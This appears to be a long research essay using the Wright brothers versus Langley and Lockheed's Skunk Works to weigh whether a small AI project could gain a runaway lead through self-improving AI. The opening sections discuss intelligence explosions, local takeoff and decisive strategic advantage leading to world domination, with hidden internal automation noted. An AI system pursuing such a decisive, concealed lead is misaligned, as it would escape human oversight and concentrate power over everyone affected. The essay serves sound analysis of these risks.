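# Small teams that outpaced industries and states in technology, and what they imply for self-improving AI

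## The question, and how historical cases can answer it

In December 1903 Wilbur and Orville Wright, two bicycle makers from Ohio, flew a powered aeroplane. Orville later recalled that inventing it had cost them about $1,000. The US War Department had paid Samuel Langley, the secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, $50,000 to build an aeroplane, but according to the National Park Service's *Wilbur and Orville*, his machines never flew.

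The history of technology has more cases of this kind. A few Polish mathematicians broke the German Enigma cipher in the 1930s, when the larger British and French services could not. The Skunk Works, a small design group inside Lockheed, built new aircraft in months. Teams of about a dozen people have written software that firms with thousands of engineers then bought. What lets a small group get ahead of much larger efforts, and would it also work for an AI system that improves AI?

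People who write about AI have asked the second question for some time. Katja Grace (2014) proposed studying the Manhattan Project, Bletchley Park, the Skunk Works and the Stuxnet computer worm to find out how large an innovative project can grow and still stay secret. Her proposal appears in *Superintelligence 7*, a guide to one chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

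### Self-improving AI and the runaway lead

Self-improving AI is AI that does research that makes it or its successors more capable, so that later research goes faster. The "self" is a little misleading, because the system may just help build the next model without rewriting its own code. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that the word describes only the structure of the process, which feeds back into itself.

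Writers also disagree about how much of the work the AI must do before the common term "recursive self-improvement" applies. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it even where humans still do almost everything. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and adds that "we are not there yet". In the broader sense, recursive self-improvement has already begun. AI agents now write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026), while people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

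An intelligence explosion is a period in which self-improving AI makes progress faster and faster. The phrase comes from I. J. Good, a statistician and former Bletchley Park codebreaker. In 1965 he argued, in a passage Ord quotes, that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every human at intellectual activities could design still better machines. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe it roughly as years of advances compressed into months or less. In their account, better AI provides a larger and faster research workforce, which then produces better AI. They also note that this loop could slow down because good ideas get harder to find, experiments need data and compute (the processing power used to train, test and run AI systems), some tasks may resist automation, and long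 training runs can't be hurried.

None of this implies that the explosion would happen in one place. All the leading projects might speed up together, leaving none far ahead. In a local takeoff, an intelligence explosion inside one project would instead leave all the others far behind. Yudkowsky contrasts local with distributed explosions in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, and has argued for years with the economist Robin Hanson about which to expect.

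Speed matters so much to that dispute because the same lead (how far one group is ahead of the next, measured in time) produces a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. Suppose two projects follow the same path, with one three months behind the other. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.2 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is eight times as capable. Ord likewise argues that self-improvement widens the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, which makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

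The extreme case is what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a guest note to Grace's guide, explained why that would be unusual. New technologies normally spread, and a small group with a better technology still does further research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, unless its advantage outweighs the difference in size. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a productivity gain of something like 10,000-fold. Historical cases might show when a small group's advantage has outweighed its small size, and for how long, but they can't show whether AI will provide a gain that large.

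### Four ways to count a team

Were the Wrights a small team? That depends on whom one counts, and there are at least four places to stop.

The narrowest count includes only the core team, the people who work on the project itself and know its purpose. For the Wrights, that is the two brothers and a little help. A second count adds the parent organisation. *Winning Without Subsidies* (Grinder and Cooper, 2017) points out that the brothers paid for their work with profits from their bicycle business. They therefore stay small on this count too, but the Skunk Works does not, because its parent was one of the largest aircraft makers in the United States.

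The third count adds the suppliers. Together, the parent, funders, outside laboratories and suppliers make up the supporting organisation, which is everyone whose work the core team uses without having to do it. A modern software team of ten people, for example, relies on the many more people who make its chips, compilers and data centres.

The fourth count includes inherited knowledge, and by that measure no team is small. Even Langley counts as a contributor to the Wrights' work. Tom Crouch, a Smithsonian curator, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that when the brothers were deciding whether to take up the problem, Langley's reputation and his successful flying models "proved to them the thing could be done".

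A fair comparison counts the same things on both sides, but popular accounts often don't. "Two brothers against the Smithsonian" compares one side's core team with the other side's parent organisation. Spending comparisons have the same problem. Grinder and Cooper put Langley's spending at 70 times the Wrights', but the ratio is 50 if only the War Department's payment to Langley is counted. Orville's figure of $1,000 for the brothers' spending also leaves out the value of their own time.

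AI projects make team size even harder to measure. Anthropic says a firm of 100 people can increasingly match the output of one ten times its size, because each person directs a pyramid of AI agents. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems can do expert-level AI research at running costs like today's, a single leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Such companies now employ thousands of people. According to the same paper, they are also deploying more capital, as a share of US GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program combined. A project like that is small only in its human head count, and lessons from a bicycle shop may not apply to it. Very few people could still control it, which is why Bostrom, in Grace's summary, distinguishes the size of the group that works on a project from the size of the group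 that controls it.

### Four ways to be ahead

"Outpaced" is just as ambiguous. A group can be first to an idea, first to a working prototype, first to production, or dominant for years afterwards, and few groups manage all four. British government cryptographers had the idea of public-key cryptography several years before the academics who published it, but had to keep it secret. The Wrights were first to a working prototype. Smithsonian Magazine dates Langley's second and last failure of 1903 to 8 December, less than ten days before the brothers flew. The Wrights' lead lasted until somebody else had a working aeroplane. Langley never had one, so the days between his failure and their flight don't measure that lead.

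Lasting dominance is the hardest to identify. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, gives the example of Henry Cort's puddling process, which made iron cheap in Britain. The process brought Britain no great monopoly profits, and its main effect on growth came only around 1815, through the precision machining it had encouraged. The United States later used machine tools to make goods with interchangeable parts, and became the leading economy.

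Even who was first can depend on how the market is defined. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) classes Xerox as a follower in the copier business. Other scholars class it as a pioneer because they define the market differently.

The distinction matters for AI because a decisive strategic advantage would require lasting dominance. Most stories about small teams are about an idea or a prototype, and a team can have both without coming close to such dominance.

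### Six conditions that might explain a small group's lead

Large groups suffer from coordination cost, the time and error that come from people having to inform, consult and wait for one another. It is tempting to stop there, but coordination cost of the ordinary kind is not enough. In a standard economic model of research, due to Charles Jones and set out by Ord, the rate of progress is proportional to

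$$L^{\lambda}, \qquad \lambda \le 1,$$

where $L$ is the number of researchers and $\lambda$ allows for duplicated work and poor coordination. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5. A group with 100 times as many researchers then makes progress 10 times as fast, which is a poor return on the extra people and still an easy win. For any positive $\lambda$ the larger group stays ahead. If a small group beats it, either extra people did actual harm or something outside the model was at work.

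There are six candidates:

1. The missing piece is an idea and not production capacity. A thousand people can share out the work of a factory, but they can't easily share out an insight. Whether AI research is like this remains unclear. Chan and colleagues report limited data suggesting that software progress alone could not produce an explosion if useful experiments need ever more compute as the largest training runs grow. Compute would then be the production capacity, and the group with the most of it would win.

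2. Tests are cheap and quick. A small group can then afford to be wrong many times. AI agents can try out many changes to code in a day, but a full training run can take three months or more.

3. A few people can decide. They also have to be the people who know the work. The Soviet Union built a rival to Silicon Valley at Zelenograd, near Moscow, and an essay from the IMF (2025) blames its failure on officials in Moscow who controlled everything, since the country had no shortage of scientific talent. Decisions there were in few hands too, just the wrong ones.

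4. Inputs made by others are available. This is the supporting organisation again. Bostrom's version, in Grace's summary, is that a successful AI project might be quite small if most of the necessary insights were already public and a small team only had to put them together.

5. Larger rivals have committed themselves to another approach, or are not trying. Langley's was to enlarge a design that had worked as a model. For AI this condition looks weak at present, because several of the richest companies in the world are openly trying to automate AI research.

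6. The group can keep its results from rivals. Secrecy does little to put a group ahead and a lot to keep it there. AI companies use their newest systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues warn that a good deal of automation could happen without outsiders seeing it.

The fourth and sixth conditions are in tension. Open knowledge helps a small team catch up with the frontier, but it also helps everyone else, so a team that caught up using public results has to stop publishing its own at the right moment. For the team, the fifth condition is mostly luck.

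### Why winners alone mislead

A researcher who found most of the six conditions in each of a dozen famous small teams would still have learned very little, because the teams were chosen for their success. This selection on the outcome hides how often similar groups failed.

Suppose 1,000 small teams and 10 large ones try to solve the same problem, and 5 of the small teams and 4 of the large ones succeed. A small team's chance of success was 0.5% and a large team's was 40%, so a large team was 80 times as likely to succeed. But someone who studied only the winners would conclude that small teams do better, because five of the nine winners are small.

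With the same numbers, it can be almost certain that some small team will succeed, even though any particular one is very unlikely to. If each of the thousand has an independent 0.5% chance, the probability of at least one success is $1 - 0.995^{1000}$, which is over 99%. Small teams also produce more successes per dollar if a large team costs more than 80 times as much as a small one. The IMF essay attributes Silicon Valley's success to having many small teams, with inventors moving between start-ups that ran many experiments at once. Few groups can pay for the compute needed to develop the most advanced AI, so the field looks more like the ten large teams than the thousand small ones.

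Failures are also hard to find afterwards. The organisational theorist Jerker Denrell has studied this problem in companies (summarised in Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2004). Firms with risky strategies tend to perform either very well or very badly, while cautious firms end up in the middle. The worst performers close or change course and leave little data behind, so anyone who looks only at successes will conclude that risk improves performance. A small team with an odd method is taking the same kind of risk.

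Knowing that examples are biased may not protect people from being swayed by them. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports a large randomised experiment in which participants saw successful firms whose founders had either all dropped out of college or all graduated, then bet on a new firm. The examples swayed their bets even though the participants acknowledged that the examples were biased.

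The kinds of evidence on small teams differ mainly in how well they avoid this selection problem. A direct contest like the one between the Wrights and Langley includes a loser, but it is a single pair. Company records give head counts, budgets and dates, but mostly winners write them. Declassified archives reveal work that nobody could publicize at the time, though governments choose what to release. Experiments address the selection problem directly because researchers pick the team before anyone knows the result, but they are rare and rather artificial. Statistics on thousands of projects include ordinary and failed work as well as famous successes, and can show how often technology makes a discontinuity, a jump equal to many years of earlier progress. They are weaker evidence on the few extreme cases that matter most here. Theory adds no cases, but it can show which assumptions a runaway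 lead depends on. Only observation of AI at work bears on AI directly, and so far it covers about two years and comes largely from the companies that build the systems.

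## A direct contest: the Wright brothers and Samuel Langley

The Wrights and Langley were both trying to build a powered aeroplane that could carry a person, and both had one ready to test in the autumn of 1903. Few historical comparisons are this close, but the two sides differed in more than size, so working out which difference mattered takes some care.

### Money, staff and years

Langley had a long head start. He had worked on flying models for about ten years when, in May 1896, one flew some 3,300 feet over the Potomac River with nobody aboard. No large engine-driven, heavier-than-air craft had done that before, according to Air & Space magazine's *This Odd Early Flying Machine Made History but Didn't Have the Right Stuff*. The War Department gave him $50,000 for a version that could carry a man, which matched the estimate he had given it in December 1898. The Smithsonian added about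 $20,000, which would explain Grinder and Cooper's ratio of 70 to 1.

The Wrights began in 1899, when Wilbur wrote to the Smithsonian for literature on flight. Orville put the cost of the powered machine at $1,000, including their train fares. Even if they had paid themselves for their labour, the total would have been under $2,000.

Langley's core team was small too. He worked unpaid, in his spare time from running the Smithsonian, and an engineer named Charles Manly took charge of the work from June 1898. They had the Smithsonian's workshops and craftsmen, and an outside engine builder in New York. Manly later wrote that the shops grew far beyond what anyone had expected and that administering them became a considerable job. The Wrights had Charlie Taylor, a machinist. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Further Gliding and Wind Tunnel Experiments* explains that they hired him in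 1901 to handle repairs and sales in their bicycle shop, and arranged for their sister Katharine to manage the business, so that they could leave for North Carolina in the middle of the cycling season.

Both core teams were small, but Langley's had far more money and the backing of a national institution. Langley asked the War Department for a free hand in buying materials, hiring help and choosing where to work, and he seems to have got it, so official interference doesn't explain the result.

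### Control before power

In a 1901 essay reprinted in Wright and Wright's *The Early History of the Airplane*, Wilbur wrote that a flying machine needed wings, an engine, and a way to balance and steer it in the air. He thought others had largely solved the first two. An 8,000-pound machine had already lifted itself off the ground, but it crashed because its operators couldn't balance or steer it. Once someone solved balance and steering, Wilbur wrote, "all other difficulties are of minor importance".

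Most designers wanted a machine that would right itself, so they set the wings in a shallow V or hung the weight low. The Wrights concluded that such machines rocked from side to side and were useful only in calm air. They chose to build a machine that would not right itself and had the pilot balance it by twisting the wings, so that one side met the air at a steeper angle and gained lift. The German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal had balanced by shifting his body. The brothers saw that this could never work on a large machine, because gusts push harder on bigger wings while the pilot weighs the same. Twisting the wings draws the correcting force from the wind, so the force grows as fast as the disturbance.

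They tried the idea on a five-foot kite in 1899 and on a full-size glider at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, in 1900. They estimated that Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air in five years, and they hoped to practise for hours at a time by flying the glider as a kite with a man on board. The glider produced too little lift for that. Wilbur estimated that they got about two minutes of practice that year, and the National Park Service's *Wright Brothers National Memorial* credits him with 10 seconds of free flight.

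### Published data that were wrong

For 1901 they built a much larger glider, and it too lifted far less than it should have. Experimenters of the time calculated lift as

$$L = k\,S\,V^{2}\,C,$$

where $L$ is the lift in pounds, $S$ the wing area in square feet and $V$ the wind speed in miles per hour. The Smeaton coefficient $k$ is the pressure of a one-mile-an-hour wind on a square foot of flat surface facing it, and $C$ is the fraction of that pressure that a curved wing gets at a particular angle. The accepted value of $k$ was 0.005, and Lilienthal's table gave $C$ as 0.545 at three degrees. The new glider had 308 square feet of wing, so in a 17-mile wind it should have lifted

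$$0.005 \times 308 \times 17^{2} \times 0.545 \approx 243 \text{ pounds}.$$

The glider and its pilot weighed 240. In practice that wind would not hold up even the empty glider, which weighed 100.

Wilbur suspected that their wind gauge read nearly 15% too high, that the Smeaton coefficient was at least 20% too large, and that Lilienthal's figure was nearly 50% too large. Multiplied together, these errors cut the expected lift to about 100 pounds. Stacking one wing above the other reduced it somewhat further. *How the Wright Brothers Took Flight*, a later account in Smithsonian magazine, attributes the shortfall to the Smeaton coefficient.

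The brothers nearly gave up, but then tested small wing shapes, first on a rig mounted on a bicycle, according to The Henry Ford's *What If Bicycles Held the Secret to Human Flight*, and then in a home-made wind tunnel. They tried up to 200 shapes and measured nearly 50 of them systematically at 19 angles each, for over 900 combinations. One result looked absurd because it showed the wind pushing harder on a square plate at 30 degrees than at 45. To check it, they built a weather vane with two plates set at 80 degrees to each other, and it swung to one side instead of pointing into the wind, as the result predicted.

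This was the step that money could most easily have bought. Langley had laboratories and had published his own measurements of air pressure, which the Wrights judged little better than guesswork at small angles. But his model had flown, so he had less reason to doubt his numbers than the Wrights had to doubt the tables, which had failed to predict how their glider would perform.

The brothers used the new data to design their 1902 glider, and made nearly 1,000 glides with it in September and October. These flights exposed a fault that no wind tunnel would have shown. Sometimes, when the pilot tried to come out of a turn, the glider slid towards the lower wing and spun into the ground. Orville suggested making the fixed tail movable, and Wilbur thought of linking it to the wing-twisting mechanism. They made about 600 of the glides after that change, according to the National Park Service.

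### Propellers and an engine

The brothers expected to borrow propeller theory from ship designers, who turned out to have only rules of thumb after a century of using propellers. So they treated a propeller as a wing travelling in a spiral and applied their own tables to it. This took months of argument, during which they often switched to each other's positions and still disagreed. Their first propellers turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than Langley or the inventor Hiram Maxim had achieved.

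The Wrights were less ambitious about the engine. Most of the motor builders they wrote to were too busy, so they designed their own, and Taylor had it running on the test block within six weeks. It produced about 12 horsepower, which they calculated was plenty.

Langley's team treated power as the hardest part. Langley had ordered a 12-horsepower engine weighing no more than 100 pounds, for delivery in February 1899, but the builder could not produce one that worked as promised. Manly reworked the design into an engine that gave 53 horsepower and weighed 125 pounds, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *The Aerodrome*. If the Wrights' engine weighed the 200 pounds they had allowed for it, Manly's gave about seven times as much power per pound. Manly's engine was one of the best in the world, but nobody could fly the airframe Langley mounted it on.

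Langley called the machine the Aerodrome and based it on his successful models. Enlarging a model is difficult because doubling every length raises the weight eightfold but the wing area only fourfold, so each square foot of wing must carry twice as much. The Wrights had run into this problem as boys, when each larger copy they made of a toy helicopter flew worse than the last. Manly knew the rule, but when he analysed the models for guidance, he found most of their parts strained beyond the point where metal springs back. Langley had built everything as light as possible and strengthened whatever broke, which gave Manly very little to calculate from.

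Manly described two routes to flight. One was to learn to control gliders and then add an engine. The other was to develop self-balancing models and enlarge them until they could carry a person. Langley's team took the second route, which under ideal conditions would need no special skill from the pilot.

### Two launches against a thousand glides

On 7 October 1903 a catapult on top of a houseboat launched the Aerodrome over the Potomac with Manly aboard. It apparently caught on the launching gear and fell into the river. It failed again on 8 December. Langley blamed the launcher both times. *Langley Aerodrome A*, an unsigned history of the machine, attributes the failures only in small part to the launcher and calls the aircraft structurally weak and aerodynamically unsound.

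The Wrights had bad luck that autumn too. Their propeller shafts failed twice and had to go back to Ohio, and the sprockets kept working loose until the brothers stuck them on with bicycle tyre cement. On 14 December Wilbur took off, climbed too steeply, stalled and broke some parts on landing. After two days of repairs, they flew four times on 17 December, into a wind of over 20 miles an hour. Orville made the first flight, which lasted 12 seconds, and Wilbur made the last, which covered 852 feet of ground in 59 seconds.

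A failed launch therefore delayed the Wrights by three days and Langley by two months. The difference in spending was even larger. Langley and his backers spent about $70,000 on two attempts with a man aboard, or $35,000 each. The Wrights spent $1,000, or about a dollar per glide. A fairer comparison counts only their five powered attempts by the end of the year, which cost about $200 each.

Langley ran many trials too, and rebuilt his models so often that he had in effect made eight or ten separate machines. But the models carried no pilot, so nobody could learn to fly by testing them.

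Manly later defended the project, writing that the team had always expected to need several launches and that a hostile press had scared away funders for more. *Rebuilding a Reputation*, a history of the affair, records that Langley asked for another $25,000 and didn't get it. Manly's complaint is reasonable, since few inventions work at the second attempt, but it also concedes that the team had picked a method that needed many tests. That method made each test slow, public and expensive, although a few hundred dollars of the grant would have bought a glider.

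In 1914 Glenn Curtiss, an aircraft maker then fighting the Wrights over patents, rebuilt Langley's Aerodrome and got it off the water on a lake at Hammondsport, New York. Proof that an earlier machine could fly would have helped his case, and the Smithsonian wanted to vindicate Langley, its late secretary. When Curtiss demonstrated the machine to the press, none of the flights lasted more than a few seconds, according to The Aviation Historian's *Politically Incorrect*. The Smithsonian then exhibited it as the first aeroplane "capable" of flight. Orville was angry enough to send the Wrights' own aeroplane to a museum in London in 1928, and it came home only after the Smithsonian had admitted how much Curtiss had changed, as Linda Hall Library's *Flying Machines* recounts. An altered machine, tested with eleven more years of knowledge, can't show what the original would have done, although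 some people took the flights as proof that Langley had been first. A flight of a few seconds also wouldn't have shown that a pilot could control the machine, and control was the weakest part of Langley's design.

### What the Wrights inherited, and who else failed

The brothers built on earlier work. Lilienthal had made more than 2,000 glides and shown that curved wings work better than flat ones. They based their gliders on the double-decked, wire-braced wing of Octave Chanute, an engineer who collected and circulated what was known about flight. Chanute also visited their camps, lent them an experienced assistant, and told them in 1901 that poor workmanship was not to blame for the missing lift, which pointed them towards the tables. Langley could draw on nearly all the same published work, so access to it can't explain why the Wrights won, but they got more out of it because they found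 out which parts were false.

Being small does not explain the Wrights' success either. Their own account lists efforts that had collapsed by 1900. Among the well-funded ones, Maxim gave up after spending $100,000, and Clément Ader's machine, built at the French government's expense, failed. Among the small ones, Lilienthal and the British experimenter Percy Pilcher died in their gliders, and Chanute and "many others" had eased off. Counting Langley and the Wrights, none of the three well-funded efforts succeeded, and one of at least four small ones did. Each of the unnamed others would lower the small efforts' success rate further, and the list itself was written by the winners.

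Lilienthal is the strongest counterexample to the idea that cheap trials were enough. He made twice as many glides as the Wrights had by the end of 1902, but he lacked a way of balancing that would work in strong wind or on a larger machine. The Wrights needed both the right idea about control and enough cheap flights to get the details right. Their small budget may have pushed them towards gliders, and they wrote of their impatience with putting costly machinery on wings nobody could manage. Comparing only the Wrights and Langley can't separate the effect of having little money from the effect of choosing well.

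### How the lead disappeared

In 1904 the brothers moved to a field near Dayton and flew 105 times. They flew in the open, where electric trams passed every hour, and they invited the local newspapers. The engine ran badly on both days that reporters came, and the reporters lost interest. *Gleanings in Bee Culture*, whose editor had read about the Wrights in an Ohio paper, was one of the first magazines to report to Americans that people could now fly. By October 1905 Wilbur had flown 24.5 miles in 39 minutes.

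The Wrights then stopped flying until May 1908. The US Army had refused to meet them, and they would not show the machine to anyone without a contract. Peter Jakab, a Smithsonian curator, told Smithsonian magazine that the brothers distrusted the outside world and feared someone would copy their work before they had patents and buyers.

This kept the details from rivals fairly well. French builders copied what they knew of the 1902 glider, got it wrong, and concluded that the Wrights had never flown. By 1906 none of their machines had stayed up for more than a few seconds, and no European matched the Wrights' 59-second flight of 1903 until 1907. But the Wrights made little progress in the meantime. They built new machines in 1906 and 1907 without flying them, and the aeroplane they took back to North Carolina in 1908 was their 1905 one, with a bigger motor and two seats.

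By then others were close. A French pilot had flown for more than 20 minutes. On 4 July 1908 Curtiss flew nearly a mile, working with a small research group that Alexander Graham Bell had founded the year before. When Wilbur finally flew in public in France that summer, his control was so much better that one French pilot said, "We are as children compared with the Wrights." He later stayed up for over two hours. Yet by 1910, according to the National Park Service, the rest of the world had caught up. The Wrights' lead had lasted six or seven years from their first flight, but only about two once rivals could watch them fly. We would need data on many technologies to know whether that is typical.

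Patent litigation, the explanation historians favour, can't be the main reason the Wrights lost their lead, because the court fight began only in 1909, when the French had nearly caught up. It probably did the American industry real harm, though. The Wrights received their American patent in 1906 and sold it in 1909 to the new Wright Company, which went after competitors. The dispute with Curtiss dragged on for years, and in 1917 the government pushed manufacturers into sharing their patents because the deadlock was holding up war production.

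State spending has the same problem. European governments bought military aircraft much more eagerly than the US government did, and between 1909 and 1914 the US Army's air arm had only 29 factory-built machines. This explains why America fell behind later. An American order in 1905 might have mattered more, because it would have kept the Wrights flying.

Secrecy and design fit the timing of the Wrights' lost lead better. While the Wrights negotiated, more and more European makers tried different layouts, and after 1908 they could combine these with what they had seen of the Wrights' control system. The French put the propeller in front and the elevator at the back, replaced the launching rail with wheels, and used ailerons (hinged flaps on the wings) instead of twisting the whole wing as the Wrights did. The Wrights had adopted some of these changes themselves by 1911. Two people had been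 enough to work out how to control an aircraft, but once everyone knew how, progress depended on how many designs people could build and fly, and the Wrights' more numerous rivals overtook them. Wilbur died of typhoid in 1912, and Orville designed no more aircraft.

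## Company and CIA records: Lockheed's Skunk Works

The Wrights solved only one problem, so it is hard to tell how much being a small team helped them. The Skunk Works, a small design group inside Lockheed, is a better test because it built one new aircraft after another from 1943, with Clarence "Kelly" Johnson as its manager for three decades. Lockheed also ran projects without Johnson's methods, and at least once it switched a failing project to them.

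The records are less satisfactory. Most of the well-known figures come from two memoirs, by Johnson and his successor, Ben Rich. They aren't independent, since Rich, in *Skunk Works*, thanks the people who gave him access to Johnson's logbooks. The best check is *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance*, a once-secret history by the CIA historians Pedlow and Welzenbach (1992). The CIA at first blacked out many of the prices and staff numbers in it, but its fuller 2013 release of one chapter, *Developing the U-2*, restored most of those that matter here.

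### A jet fighter in 143 days

In June 1943 the US Army's air arm wanted a jet fighter to counter Germany's Me 262, and Johnson promised a prototype, the XP-80, in 180 days, though one of Lockheed's own accounts gives the figure as 150. Lockheed was already building about 28 aircraft a day and had almost no people, machines or floor space to spare. Robert Gross, the head of the company, told Johnson to go ahead if he could find his own. Johnson recruited about 105 shop workers and 22 engineers he had worked with before, for a total of 23 engineers including himself. He bought out a local machine shop for its tools. The group worked behind walls made of shipping crates, with a rented circus tent for a roof, according to Invention & Technology.

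*Managing Lockheed's Skunk Works* (Good Science Project, 2024), drawing on Johnson's memoir, recounts that he delivered the aircraft on day 143. It first flew on 8 January 1944, seven months after the contract, so the 143 days don't include the wait before the first flight. The next version, built around a new American engine, took 132 days. By Johnson's count, manufacturers eventually built more than 6,000 aircraft of the type.

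Another American jet, Bell's XP-59A, flew in October 1942, before the XP-80, and the Germans and British had flown jets even earlier. Pedlow and Welzenbach nevertheless call the XP-80 the nation's first jet, and they date the founding of the Skunk Works to 1945, so the CIA history needs checking too, at least on events before the CIA existed. The XP-80 used a British engine because the American one Johnson wanted would not have been ready in time. The aircraft is evidence that a small group could very quickly build a good fighter around someone else's engine, but not that it could get ahead of the rest of the world.

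### The U-2 and the aircraft the Air Force preferred

The case that the Skunk Works had a real lead rests on the U-2. In 1953 the US Air Force wanted an aircraft that could take photographs from 70,000 feet, where its planners hoped Soviet defences could not reach it. Its engineers decided not to approach the major manufacturers because they thought a smaller company would give the job higher priority and produce a better aircraft sooner. They paid Bell and Fairchild to study new designs and asked Martin to adapt its B-57 bomber.

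The Air Force had tried to get the benefits of smallness by picking small firms, and Lockheed was one of the big firms it left out. The U-2 is therefore an odd example of the small beating the large, because those small firms lost to a small group inside a large company.

Skunk Works benefited from its parent company's connections. Jack Carter, who had recently left the Air Force for Lockheed, heard about the competition while visiting an old friend at the Pentagon. Johnson cultivated such contacts as well. *Kelly Johnson, Skunk Works And The Days When America Did The Biggest Things* (Dean, 2026) describes him as constantly talking to people in defence and intelligence to learn what they would want next.

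Johnson's design was essentially a glider with a jet engine. He gave the fuselage of Lockheed's F-104 fighter long, thin wings, and saved weight by making the aircraft strong enough for only 2.5 times the force of gravity, instead of the military standard of 5.33. The Air Force turned it down in June 1954 because it had a single, unproven engine and no normal landing gear, and because the Air Force had already committed itself to the Martin aircraft. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force, walked out of a briefing on it. In September Bell got a contract for 28 aircraft of its own design, the X-16.

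Prominent scientists advising the government thought the Air Force had chosen badly and helped persuade President Eisenhower, who approved the project on 24 November 1954 and gave it to the CIA. By 3 December Johnson had pulled 25 engineers off other Lockheed projects, though he could not tell their supervisors why. The first U-2 left the factory on 25 July 1955. It took off by accident during a taxi test on 1 August and made its first planned flight three days later, just over eight months after Eisenhower's decision. That was early enough to cause the cancellation of the X-16, according to Air & Space's *That New Black Magic*. Martin's adapted bomber flew some missions, but its wings developed fatigue cracks.

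Bell had been working on its design since July 1953 and had a production contract two months before Lockheed had any approval, so a head start can't explain Lockheed's result. Existing tooling may explain some of it. According to the CIA chapter, only the wings and tail were unique to the U-2, and Lockheed made everything else with the F-104's jigs and dies. In comments published with Richelson's *The Secret History of the U-2* (2013), the aviation historian Chris Pocock doubts this because a change of engine had forced Lockheed to reshape the rear fuselage. Even if he is right, a good deal of expensive equipment was already available, paid for by the larger company.

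Lockheed charged $18,977,597 for 20 aircraft, including a profit of $1,952,055. The contract figure was $22.5 million. The price came to less than $1 million per aircraft, but it excluded the engines, which the Air Force supplied, and the cameras and pilots' life-support gear, for which the CIA had kept back $12.5 million.

### Who counts as the team

Sources disagree about how many people designed the U-2. Air & Space reports that Johnson assigned about 50 engineers. The CIA chapter reports that 25 people started on a 45-hour week and that the staff gradually grew to 81, working 65 hours. The figure of 50 could be a count taken during that growth. The CIA's historians took their numbers from Johnson's project log, so the numbers don't independently confirm his account, although a log kept at the time is better evidence than a memoir written thirty years later. Head counts also understate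 the labor, since 81 people working 65 hours a week put in as much time as about 130 people working 40.

The size of the customer's staff is harder to establish. Johnson wrote that the CIA and the Air Force together never had more than six representatives at the Skunk Works for the U-2 and the later SR-71. But the CIA's staffing plan of April 1955 listed 25 people at project headquarters alone, and 357 in all once the aircraft were flying from a test site and three foreign bases. Both can be true, since six people dealt with Johnson while many more hired pilots, ran bases and maintained aircraft. The 357 included 156 contract employees, among them the pilots, Lockheed's maintenance crews and other firms' support staff for equipment such as the cameras. None of these counts includes the people at other companies who developed the engine, the fuel and the cameras.

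### Why changes took hours

Johnson had asked Lockheed for an experimental department because he thought the company's growth was slowing design. Administration, purchasing and other support departments separated the people who drew parts from the people who made them. At the Skunk Works he put the engineers and draftsmen within 50 feet of the assembly line. When a part gave trouble, the engineers called the mechanics over to the drafting table, agreed on a change and pencilled it on the drawing. They could usually fix a design fault in hours instead of the normal days or weeks. Rich described the same habits on a project twenty years later, with designers spending at least a third of the day on the shop floor and two or three shop workers usually up in the design room.

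Decisions were quick for a similar reason. An engineer with a problem could get a yes or a no from Johnson on the spot, and Johnson could telephone his Air Force counterpart and get an answer the same morning. All this reduces the work of coordination, partly because fewer people need to know something and partly because they hear it sooner.

Johnson condensed his practice into 14 rules. Only one of them is about the size of the contractor's team, which he wanted at 10% to 25% of the usual number of people. Six others also concern the project's own affairs:

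- The manager has nearly complete control.
- Drawings are simple and easy to change.
- There are few reports, though important work goes on record.
- Every month, someone works out what the whole project will cost by the end.
- Outsiders stay out.
- Pay does not depend on how many people someone supervises.

The other seven rules depend on the customer and the suppliers. The customer should keep its project office small, agree on the specification before signing, pay on time, trust the contractor and talk with it daily, and let the contractor test-fly the aircraft it builds. The contractor should be free to find its own subcontractors, who should do most of their own inspection. A company can't adopt these seven rules by itself, which is one reason so few have managed to copy the Skunk Works.

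The CIA was close to an ideal customer. It could spend money without public accounts or competitive bidding, and it told Lockheed what the U-2 had to achieve but left the company to decide how to build it, which the Air Force's technical specifications would have dictated. When Lockheed needed cash before the contract was ready, Richard Bissell, the economist who ran the project at the CIA, wrote a cheque for $1.25 million and posted it to Johnson's home. Secrecy usually helps a group keep a lead, but here it also helped to create one, because most of the people who might have slowed the U-2 down didn't know it existed.

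Giving one person so much authority is risky because that person can be wrong. Johnson's judgement was usually excellent, but he was wrong about stealth. In the 1970s Denys Overholser, a mathematician at the Skunk Works, found a Soviet paper, openly published nine years earlier, on how to calculate radar reflections from surfaces. He and a colleague wrote a program that treated an aircraft as a collection of flat triangles and added up their reflections. It produced an ugly shape that promised to be almost invisible to radar. Johnson called the calculations "theoretical claptrap" and lost a 25-cent bet when a wooden model confirmed them. By then he was a retired consultant, so Rich could ignore him and build what became the F-117. If this had happened a few years earlier, when Johnson was still in charge, his authority might have let him stop the project.

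### The parts that other firms made

The Skunk Works could keep its team small partly because other organisations did some of the hardest work. Pratt & Whitney adapted its J57 engine, already in production for bombers, to run at altitudes where the air was so thin that most engines would go out. Ordinary fuel would have boiled away there, so Shell developed a new kerosene. Making it took ingredients that Shell normally used in its fly spray, which caused a nationwide shortage of the spray. James Baker, a Harvard lens designer, reworked existing Air Force cameras with the firms Perkin-Elmer and Hycon, and had begun work on a better camera before the CIA adopted the aircraft. The David Clark Company made pressure suits to keep the pilots' blood from boiling.

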